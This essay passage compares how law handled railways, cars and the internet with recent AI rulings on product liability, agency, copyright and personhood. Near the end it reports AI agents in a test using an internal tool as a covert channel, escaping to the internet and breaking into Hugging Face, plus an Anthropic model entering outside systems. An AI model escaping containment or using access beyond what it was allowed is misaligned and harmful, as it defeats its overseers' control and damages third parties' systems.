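The Texas law is the kind Lessig hoped to avoid. He expected courts to reject rules that burdened adults when a less burdensome rule would work, but in 2025 the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test that did not require Texas to choose the least burdensome method. His fears about identity checks had some foundation. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, links the move away from checks on individual sites to the security risks of those checks. It cites a data breach at the chat service Discord that may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

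California's law will also test a point that Lessig made in a footnote. A government can order a company to put a feature in its software, but if the code is open, users can take the feature out. Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027* (2026) reports that the law's definition of an operating system provider is wide enough to include Linux, which volunteers help to write and anyone may alter. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the bill passed with overwhelming support from both parties, and the technology press only later began to ask what "operating system" meant. As with the Locomotive Acts, legislators had a familiar product in mind and wrote a definition that covered much more.

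### Is there a law of the internet?

Joseph Sommer, a banking lawyer writing at about the same time as Lessig, took Easterbrook's side with better historical evidence. His *Against Cyberlaw* argued that technology affects law mainly by changing what people do, which the law then regulates. The cotton gin had enormous consequences for American law because it made slavery more profitable, but nobody calls the law of race relations the law of the cotton gin. Similarly, road accidents are the standard example of a tort, but tort law is not the law of the automobile.

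Huddy's treatise on cars supports him on this. It treated car law as a separate subject and sold for decades, but most of what it covered now belongs to the ordinary law of accidents, insurance and criminal procedure.

Sommer also made the good point, in reply to Johnson and Post, that a community could govern itself and still be subject to national law. Banks had long run an international network that dealt in little but authenticated messages, and they had written their own rules for letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller abroad. National courts also applied national law to these promises, and the bankers did not object, because the law made the promises easier to enforce.

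He warned against writing law for an imagined future. He observed that a company that guesses wrong goes bankrupt, but a bad statute can stay in force for years. The American rules on electronic bank transfers, which he thought very successful, dated from 1989, after banks had been wiring money for more than a century.

Sommer did not consider how that advice could hurt customers. The first six years of British electric lighting suggest that a premature statute can do harm, but a century is a long time to wait if the existing rules are bad. He also misjudged the internet's effect on privacy. He thought the mainframe computers of the 1950s had transformed privacy and that the internet and personal computer were "relatively insignificant" by comparison. Mainframes did prompt the first data protection laws, but they could not track people as they browsed from shop to shop, as websites and phones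 now do.

Whether he was right about fields of law depends on what counts as a field. Sommer distinguished a body of legal doctrine, which has its own principles, from a legal practice, which is the work lawyers do for a type of client. Entertainment law, for example, is a practice that combines contracts, copyright and tax. By that test, internet law is a thriving practice. H2O's *An Open Internet Law Casebook* is one of many texts for teaching it. Law firms have teams for privacy alone, and Troutman's team of Hamady and Dolen expects California's age law to affect nearly every app developer operating in the state.

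Andrew Murray, a professor at the London School of Economics, was gloomy about internet law even though he had written a leading textbook on it. In *Looking Back at the Law of the Horse*, Murray (2013) told a conference of internet lawyers that Easterbrook's criticism still weighed on them. He thought Lessig had shown that studying the internet could be useful to other lawyers, but had never refuted the claim that internet law was not a separate legal subject. Murray feared that it would disappear as a subject, as railroad law had.

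Some of his evidence was about the field's status. The steering board for a British government report on the digital economy had three journalists and no internet lawyers. A parliamentary committee on privacy, set up largely because Twitter users kept breaking court orders, devoted 27 days of evidence to old media and three to new media. These figures show whom politicians listened to, but not whether internet law has principles of its own.

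Since then the EU has adopted its data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, and Britain has passed the Online Safety Act. Lawyers who know these laws are in demand, so the early end Murray feared has not come. But most of the new work comes from statutes that regulate particular businesses, and Sommer had accepted that an industry such as banking could have its own body of law. Neither he nor Easterbrook has clearly lost the argument about doctrine.

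### Scoring the forecasts

It is hard to see what evidence could have proved these writers wrong. Anyone who wants to can classify almost any internet case as a matter of contract, property or injury, so most evidence can't refute the claim that general law suffices. Johnson and Post made an exception for governments protecting "vital" interests, and a government can call nearly anything vital. None of these writers gave probabilities, and few gave dates.

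Later writers also had more evidence. Goldsmith published two years after Johnson and Post, when CompuServe had begun looking for national filters and China and Singapore were already sending traffic through filtered servers. He read this evidence well, but Johnson and Post did not have most of it.

Several of these predictions were meant to influence what happened. Barlow sent his declaration with an email admitting to "characteristic grandiosity" and hoping it would become "a great shout". Johnson and Post wanted governments to hold back, which gave them a reason to call regulation futile. Goldsmith claimed less, and said he was not arguing that regulation was a good idea. His forecasts were the most accurate of the group, perhaps because he was not trying to win support for a cause.

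The best-known forecasts are also an unrepresentative sample. Boing Boing (2016) wrote on the twentieth anniversary of Barlow's declaration that it survives "both as inspiration and as a straw man", and a more cautious text would have been less useful as either. The H2O casebook pairs Goldsmith with Johnson and Post for students to judge who has the better argument. Many practising lawyers must have told their clients in 1996 that foreign courts would continue to cause them trouble, but that advice doesn't get reprinted.

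## Counts of lawsuits: did courts misjudge railway and car accidents?

Famous rulings, like famous forecasts, are not representative, because a case becomes famous only if later lawyers find it useful. Historians argued for years, mostly from appeals, about how American courts had treated people hurt by trains. Some of them then went to county courthouses and counted the lawsuits.

### The rules that blocked claims

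Three rules of nineteenth-century American law could prevent an injured person from getting compensation. The negligence rule required injured people to prove that the other side had been careless, and the contributory negligence rule barred their claims if they had been careless too. Under the fellow-servant rule, a worker injured by a colleague's carelessness could not get compensation from the company, although a passenger injured in the same crash could.

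South Carolina's appeals court was the first in America to use the fellow-servant rule, in an 1841 railway case. *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* made the rule famous the next year. Nicholas Farwell drove locomotives for two dollars a day. In 1837 another employee left a switch in the wrong position, the engine ran off the track, and Farwell lost his right hand. Chief Justice Shaw reasoned that an engine driver's wages already included extra pay for the danger, and he expected the rule to make workers watch each other.

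Farwell's lawyer answered that a driver had no way of watching a switchman, who worked in a different part of the business. Shaw rejected this, partly because he thought it would be too hard to say where one department ended and another began. The lawyer understood better how a railway worked. A man in a workshop can see whether the person next to him is drunk, but a driver relied on switchmen he passed at speed. Anyone who had ridden on a train by 1842 could have known that. Congress abolished the rule for interstate railways in 1908, 66 years after the decision. By 1920 most states had adopted workers' compensation, which pays fixed sums for accidents at work whoever was at fault.

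The rule affected many people. In 1889, one in every 117 people who worked aboard American trains died on the job and one in twelve was injured, according to figures cited in Russell's *Historical Study of Personal Injury Litigation* (1991). At that rate, someone who did the work for ten years had about an 8 per cent chance of dying on the job.

### Did judges subsidise industry?

In *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), the historian Morton Horwitz argued that judges had changed accident law to help business. In his account, liability for injuries was generally strict before the nineteenth century. Judges then replaced strict liability with negligence, which spared railways and factories much of the cost of the injuries they caused. He saw this as a subsidy that victims paid for and no legislature had to approve.

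Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, tested this by reading every published appellate tort case from nineteenth-century New Hampshire and California. (A tort is a wrong, such as causing an injury, for which the victim can sue.) He reported in 1981 that judges in both states had been strict with large industries and concerned about victims. He later studied South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware and reached much the same conclusion. Peter Karsten, another historian cited in the Open Casebook notes, also found that people suing for negligence had faced no new obstacles.

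Schwartz read every case instead of choosing a few leading ones, which was an improvement because he could not leave out decisions he disliked, but he did set some aside as special. Russell points out that 14 of the 18 South Carolina appeals over personal injuries before 1860 concerned injuries to enslaved people, which Schwartz discussed separately. Schwartz also treated railway workers as an exception to the courts' general kindness, because the fellow-servant rule plainly harmed them. That exception is large, since 64 per cent of the employees who died at work in Massachusetts in the 1850s and 1860s had worked for railways, and it means his general claim applies mainly to passengers and bystanders.

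Russell's other example is *State v. Tupper* (1838), the first published South Carolina appeal about a railway. The legislature had let the company extend its track towards Charleston's wharves on condition that it used no steam engines past Line Street. The company used them anyway, and the court ruled against it to enforce that condition, although the judge wrote as if he were about to classify a new technology, calling railways new and growing and asking "how shall they be treated in law?" Schwartz instead took the decision as evidence that judges held railways to a strict standard. The dispute was also about local interests. Rich planters did not want the line near their homes, and the carters who took goods from the depot to the wharves, many of them free black men, would have lost their work.

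Later work gives Horwitz some support. Gifford notes that by 1989 Schwartz himself accepted that negligence had become a formal legal category only by the middle of the nineteenth century, and no longer wanted to make sweeping statements about how new it was. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz*, a later commentary, finds that he mostly read the record correctly but overstated the strength of the principle of liability for fault. None of this proves Horwitz's claim about motive. Judges could have preferred negligence because they thought it unfair to make a careful person pay, and an opinion written for either reason would look much the same.

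### How many people sued

The trial-court records suggest that both sides were arguing about rules that few injured people ever tried to use.

| Court | Years | Cases counted | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, Missouri | 1820–65 | 57 tort suits out of 1,016 | 5.6% |
| Chippewa County, Wisconsin | 1854–64 | 5 tort suits out of 291 | 1.7% |
| New York County | 1870 | 32 tort judgments out of 5,102 | 0.6% |
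| New York County | 1910 | Tort judgments | 11.8% |
| Alameda County, California | 1880–1910 | 675 personal injury suits | About 2% |
| Three West Virginia counties | 1872–75 | Tort cases | 3.1% |
| Three West Virginia counties | 1891–95 | Tort cases | 6.2% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some historians counted suits and others judgments, and torts include matters such as property damage. Still, the courts in all these places spent most of their time on other things, above all unpaid debts. In one South Carolina district, all of the more than 100 judgments in the spring of 1845 were for debt.

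The West Virginia figures come from Munger's *Social Change and Tort Litigation* (1987), which is based on more than 36,000 coded cases from 1872 to 1940. Railways and coal mines had transformed these counties, and the population of one of them, Fayette, grew almost sixfold between 1870 and 1900. The number of accident suits rose with the population, but their share fell back to 3.9 per cent after 1895 and did not pass its earlier peak until after 1930. Workers' compensation, which West Virginia adopted in 1913, must explain some of the later figures but cannot explain the fall in the 1890s.

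Munger also read a random third of Fayette County's tort files, and he opens with a case that readers of law reports would not find. In 1899 a fire broke out in a row of houses in Fayetteville, and Annie Jones, who lived two doors away, carried her belongings outside. Her landlord, Middleburg, dynamited the house next to the fire to stop it from spreading, and burning debris destroyed everything she had saved. She sued him for $300. The jury found that he had not been negligent, and she did not appeal. An appeals court might have ruled for her, since many held people who used dynamite strictly liable.

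In New York the number of tort judgments rose almost 23-fold between 1870 and 1910. The historian Randolph Bergstrom, whose figures Russell quotes, rejected several explanations: the growth of the city, the number of accidents, lawyers who charged only if they won, and changes in the law. Trial judges gave juries much the same instructions in 1910 as in 1870, whatever the appeals courts had done in the meantime. He concluded that New Yorkers had stopped accepting injuries as bad luck and had begun to hold other people responsible. That explanation is hard to test because he reached it by eliminating the others. But his evidence on jury instructions makes it unlikely that rules more favorable to plaintiffs led more people to sue.

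### Did accidents change the law, or did lawsuits come later?

Gifford thinks Horwitz and his critics both paid too much attention to which social class would bear the losses. He thinks new machines change accident law through four things: how often they injure people, how badly, how hard it is to prove who was responsible, and how useful they seem. By this reasoning, courts gave up strict liability because it would have burdened a valued industry with enormous claims.

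In the 1890s American railway accidents killed about 6,000 people a year and injured another 40,000. Gifford attributes the change to negligence in the mid-nineteenth century largely to a great increase in claims. His evidence is that reported injury cases in New York, Connecticut and Pennsylvania rose from a handful in the early 1820s to hundreds in the early 1890s. Those dates are seventy years apart, so they cannot show whether the claims came before the new rule or after it. Trial court records suggest that most came after, since New York County had only 32 tort judgments in 1870, a generation after *Farwell*.

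Part of Gifford's argument holds despite this. Judges could see that one derailment might cripple thirty people without waiting for thousands of suits, and they may have acted on that prospect. He also explains why so few people had sued. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, the parties to a lawsuit could not normally testify in it, so a man run over on an empty road might have no witness. States began to repeal this ban in 1848, and 31 had done so by the 1880s. But New York had let parties testify since 1857, and its courts still had almost no accident cases in 1870.

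Horwitz's theory has trouble with the same dates. If hardly anyone sued in 1850, a rule that made it harder to win saved the railways very little money that year. The same rule could have saved them a great deal by 1900, when suits had become common, but that would make the subsidy partly an accident. Perhaps the rules kept the number of suits by railway workers down by convincing them that they would lose. However, Russell cites a study of English pollution during the Industrial Revolution in which neighbours rarely sued even though judges were often unsympathetic to manufacturers. Lawsuits were expensive, and it was hard to prove which chimney the smoke had come from.

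In *Railroads and American Law* (2001), James Ely treats the supposed bias towards railways as a myth, according to Davies's review of the book, *American Legal Revolutions and How They Happen*. Ely sees legislatures and courts siding sometimes with the companies and sometimes with shippers, landowners, workers or the injured, depending on who had influence and what the public wanted at the time. He also complains that regulators' controls were "invariably directed against earlier problems", and Davies notes that his sympathies are with free markets. Ely's view fits the mixed record on railways better than a theory of steady favouritism does, though there was still a pattern in who did worse, since workers on trains fared worse than passengers for most of the century.

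### What injured people received

In *Civil Wrongs*, Friedman (1987) studied the personal injury suits brought between 1880 and 1900 in Alameda County, which includes Oakland, and in the federal court for northern California. He found that most accident victims got little from the system. Suits were rare compared with accidents, and most plaintiffs settled or gave up before a full trial. Those who reached a jury usually won damages, so jury verdicts alone would make the system look more generous than it was.

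He partly blames the legal rules, but he also thinks that people expected little and that employers handled injuries in ways that discouraged claims. Companies could be skilful at discouraging claims from other victims too. In 1893 a trade journal printed one streetcar company's method for handling complaints. The company suspended the employee who was at fault, then often sent him to find the injured person, apologise and ask for a letter requesting his reinstatement. The company had found that a complainant "in humble circumstances" felt honoured to hear from a great railroad.

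*More Civil Wrongs* (Friedman and Russell, 1990) continued the Alameda study to 1910, covering every injury suit of the new decade instead of a sample. Of the 675 injury suits filed in the county from 1880 to 1910, 340 were against railways, streetcar companies and a few steamship lines. The total averages about 22 suits a year, in a county where a single streetcar system was constantly injuring people.

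The awards in the law reports were large. California had let relatives sue for a death since the 1870s, as Britain already did under the Fatal Accidents Act. In 1882 the state's Supreme Court upheld $10,000 for a father who lost all five of his children when a train hit their wagon, and in 1895 it considered an award of $14,000 against an Oakland streetcar company. Most people who got anything got far less. Russell (2024), in *Claims on the Tracks*, used the records of the lawyer for the county's main streetcar company to work out that its claims department paid an average of $127.32 to people who never went to court, so the $14,000 award was about 110 times the average payment.

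Russell (2023), in *Blood on the Tracks*, calculates that streetcars injured about one in 331 urban Americans in 1907. At that rate, they would have injured about 1,000 people that year in a city of 331,000. The example below shows how those people's claims might have gone. The $127 is Russell's average, rounded, and the example's other figures are invented.

| What happened | People | Total they received |
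|---|---|---|
| Made no claim | 700 | $0 |
| Claimed, and the company refused | 70 | $0 |
| Claimed and accepted $127 | 200 | $25,400 |
| Sued, then gave up | 10 | $0 |
| Sued and settled for $600 | 10 | $6,000 |
| Lost at trial | 5 | $0 |
| Won $500 at trial | 3 | $1,500 |
| Won $5,000 at trial, and again on appeal | 2 | $10,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | $42,900 |

Only 215 of the 1,000 injured people received any money, and the average across all 1,000 was about $43. The company appealed only the two large verdicts, so only those two cases are in the law reports. A historian relying on those reports would conclude that injured people always won and received $5,000 each.

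The error could as easily go the other way. If the company had paid the two large verdicts without appealing, and two of the people who lost at trial had appealed and lost again, the law reports would contain only defeats for injured people. The same thousand accidents would then look like evidence for Horwitz instead of Schwartz. Real law reports contain both kinds of appeal, in proportions that depend on who had the money and motive to appeal.

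Russell's conclusion about the California streetcar companies falls between the two theories. Few cases went to trial, plaintiffs lost about half of their lawsuits, and the winners received so little that he compares the court's effect on the company to a flea bite. This rules out Schwartz's view that courts were generous to plaintiffs, at least for streetcars. But Russell also found no sign that anybody was deliberately subsidising the companies. His evidence is unusually complete because it connects the company's own payments with lawsuits and appeals, though it comes from one state and much of it from one company.

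### The committee that counted car accidents

By the late 1920s the car had become the main cause of accident suits. The Columbia University committee, which reported in 1932, followed up almost 9,000 cases of injury or death from car accidents in several states to find out what the victims or their families had actually received. Nobody had done this for victims of railway accidents when those accidents were happening.

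The finding Nixon quoted, that plaintiffs won about two thirds of the verdicts in four cities, makes victims' chances of compensation look better than they were. Few claims reached a verdict, and for most victims compensation depended mainly on whether the driver had insurance. Well over four fifths of victims received something when the driver was insured, but only about a quarter did when he was not, and in those cases the share was even lower for families who had lost someone. Most American drivers at the time had no insurance. A lawyer would rarely take a case to a jury against someone who could not pay, so the verdicts mostly leave out the victims who were least likely to be compensated.

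The money was also badly distributed. People with minor injuries often received more than they had lost, because insurers would rather pay a small claim than fight it, while people with permanent injuries usually received much less.

The committee proposed treating car accidents like accidents at work. Every car owner would have to carry insurance, which would pay anyone the car injured according to a fixed scale, whether or not the driver had been careless. A board would decide claims instead of a jury. In exchange, victims would give up the right to sue and any payment for pain.

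Lawyers and insurers opposed the plan, and both had business to lose, but some of their objections were reasonable. An employer knows its workers and their wages and can add the cost of accidents to its prices, while a motorist may hit a stranger and has no customers to charge. Nobody could say what the plan would cost, because it would pay many people who were then getting nothing. The comparison with employers depended on whether the cost could be spread, and the committee could answer that insurance would spread it among motorists much as prices spread it among customers.

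Saskatchewan in Canada introduced a version of the plan in 1946, but no American state passed a no-fault law for car accidents until Massachusetts did in 1970. That was 38 years after the committee had shown what was wrong. The Massachusetts law was more limited than the plan and still let people with serious injuries sue.

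## Rulings and laws so far: what AI has been held to be

The best-known AI rulings are no more typical than the streetcar appeals were, and many settle less than their publicity suggests. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if it were. Summary judgment, a decision on the evidence without a trial, carries more weight, but other courts need not follow it. Lower courts must follow the appeals court above them. By December 2026, American appeals courts had decided whether a machine can be an author and whether one legal-search company had trained its software lawfully. Most other answers came from trial judges or new statutes.

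### Product, service or speech

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play human characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. What she had to prove depended on how the law classified the chatbot.

| If the chatbot is | The injured person normally has to prove |
|---|---|
| A product | That a defect caused the harm, even if the maker was careful |
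| A service | That the company failed to take reasonable care |
| Speech | Much more, and the claim may fail outright, because the First Amendment protects most speech |

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words, but Conway was not prepared to call them speech at that stage. In July she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the best-known ruling that a chatbot is a product.

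Her distinction has a sensible precedent. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but accepted that an aeronautical chart could be one, because pilots use it like a compass. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot, since the same training shapes both how the software behaves and what it writes.

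Other families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the case brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Plaintiffs' lawyers try not to depend on a single legal classification. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a design defect under both strict liability and negligence, so part of the claim could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product.

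State governments have mostly brought claims that a court can decide without calling a chatbot a product. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of misleading parents about whether its service was safe for children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

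California's legislature also avoided calling AI a product. Since January 2026, a state law has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue. The Reichstag did something similar in 1900 when it made it a crime to take "electrical work" without deciding whether electricity was a thing. A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would define AI systems as products throughout the United States.

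The European Union has classified AI most clearly. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

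The directive still leaves part of Conway's problem unsolved, because its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a reader could not claim an Austrian newspaper was a defective product after following a column that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether the defect was in the software or only in the information.

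### Agent or tool

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and can make that other person liable. Software companies use the same word for programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booking flights after his grandmother's death relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly indicated that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because customers cannot tell which parts of a company's website are unreliable.

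In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and the possible agent here is Workday, not its software, though the case is often described as being about AI agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. The seller of an ordinary spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the employer still chooses whom to reject.

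This analogy was based on function, and it was a good one, since the law would cover an outside recruiter who did the same work. In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She has not decided in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee by 12 votes to none, according to an Assembly analysis. Defendants can still use other defences, such as arguing that their software did not cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it.

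A lawsuit that the nonprofit LASST filed in September 2026 will test this statute. It concerns OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's account, much of which comes from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model without the filters it puts on released products. The agents' only network connection was to an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. They used Artifactory as a covert message board, exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took control of the tool on 26 June.

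OpenAI shut down the compromised tool on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several computer clusters. LASST puts the number of agents at about 700.

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law and cites the new statute to block the defence that the agents acted on their own. A similar defence succeeded in *Cunningham v. Castle*, where a car owner escaped liability because his chauffeur had taken the car out for his own pleasure. Even without that defence, LASST must show what OpenAI knew, because the computer-crime law requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly". Its best evidence is probably that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after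 shutting down a tool that the agents had taken over.

LASST also has to show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. If a court finds that insufficient, it could dismiss the case without deciding who is legally responsible for the agents' actions. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). A state attorney general does not normally have to prove a personal loss. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

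European product law may leave more room for the argument that California has banned. Interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori points out that a manufacturer can argue under the Product Liability Directive that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for a company to say it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

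### Author or instrument

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act measures the length of copyright by the author's life, lets a surviving spouse and children inherit rights, and refers to the author's nationality and signature. The court found that these provisions make little sense for a machine, and that the Act consistently treats machines as tools that authors use.

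The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. The ruling is the firmest classification of AI in American law, but it covers a situation few people are in. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must add to become the author of a picture made with AI. The Copyright Office thinks writing prompts is generally not enough. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture, has challenged that view in a Colorado court.

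Britain took a different approach in a 1988 statute, which treats the person who arranged for the creation of a computer-generated work as its author. This gives the work an owner without treating the machine as one, although it can be unclear whether the user or the software company made the arrangements.

### Person or property

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The laws group AI with animals, land, water or inanimate objects, so they were aimed as much at campaigns to give rivers rights as at software. No American court was about to recognise an AI as a person when the laws passed, and the legislatures could later repeal them.

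Legal personhood does not require a mind. A company is a legal person because it is convenient to let it own property, make contracts and be sued, and under maritime law a claimant can sue a ship. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it.

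The main objection to making an AI a legal person is that an AI with no money could protect the company that built it from liability. Such a rule would have helped Air Canada and left Moffatt with no defendant able to pay. Supporters can reply that the law could require each AI to hold insurance or a compensation fund, but a legislature can order companies to insure their software without making the software a person.

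In 2024, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving advanced AI systems a few private rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. They argued that systems with goals of their own would then have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. Insurance would not remove this reason for granting rights, because it has nothing to do with finding someone to pay for accidents. The argument depends on AI systems having fairly stable goals and on courts being able to enforce a bargain against them.

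### Host or speaker

Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, so it protects a chatbot's maker only if the chatbot's answers count as other people's information. The argument for counting them that way is that the user writes the prompt and the model has learned from other people's text, so its answer resembles the extracts in a list of search results. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately, but much weaker when it composes a sentence that no person wrote.

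In May 2025 a Georgia judge decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in OpenAI's favour, applying ordinary defamation law. A journalist had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host the lawsuit did not mention, had embezzled money. OpenAI had warned users about errors, the journalist had not believed the accusation, and Walters could not show that the company had been careless or that he had suffered any loss.

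OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in that case, nor did Character Technologies in Garcia's. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the section covers generated text. At a 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that software that writes poetry goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, the activities Congress listed in the section. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the section, think it does not protect generative AI. Their view is useful evidence of what they intended, but courts have to interpret the words Congress passed. A 2023 Senate bill would have expressly excluded generative AI, but it did not become law.

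### Copying or learning

Companies train AI models on copies of books, articles and pictures. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, depending mainly on what the copier does with the work and whether that use harms the market for it. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether AI training is fair use in the same week of June 2025 and disagreed about an analogy.

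In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well, since the children might later write competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Alsup's analogy describes what happens during training, but Chhabria was concerned with copyright's purpose of protecting the income that encourages people to write. Chhabria's argument is stronger because a schoolchild who learns to write well can't produce enough books to flood a market.

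He still decided for Meta, because the 13 authors had presented almost no evidence that its model harmed their sales. He wrote that such copying would often be illegal and that his ruling did not establish that Meta had acted lawfully. Alsup ruled partly against Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. He held that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

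The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule, reached a different result on different facts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Westlaw, a legal database, adds short summaries called headnotes to court judgments. ROSS wanted to build a rival search engine that would answer questions in plain language. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments that answered it well or badly. They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

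Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although ROSS had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. ROSS had copied a competitor's work to build a substitute, advertised against Westlaw by name, and won over some of Westlaw's customers. Justice Baldwin had taken a similar view of telegraph law in 1859, writing that it was old rules applied to new circumstances.

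| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material at issue | Books, some bought and many pirated | Books from pirate libraries | 2,243 headnotes |
| What the software does | Generates new text | Generates new text | Finds passages in existing judgments |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on these authors' evidence | No |
| Level of court | Trial judge | Trial judge | Appeals court |

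Madigan (2026) writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when there are only a few ways to express an idea. This criticism has some merit because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's own language. But the trial judge had already limited his ruling to headnotes that clearly differed from the judgments.

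The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not in California or New York, where most of the large AI cases are. The judges noted that ROSS's software was not generative. A company that trains a chatbot on novels can argue on both grounds that the decision should not govern its case, though less easily if its customers use the chatbot instead of buying novels.

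European courts have also disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics to nine German songs, because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. The rulings are compatible if some models memorise particular works and others do not, which is a question of evidence about each model rather than about what AI is in general.

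### Does the AI Act cover agents that escape?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI as a product, an approach that EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) also finds in South Korea and Vietnam. Many of the Act's duties therefore depend on a company placing AI on the market or putting it into service. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations during another. Google disclosed a similar case in September 2026.

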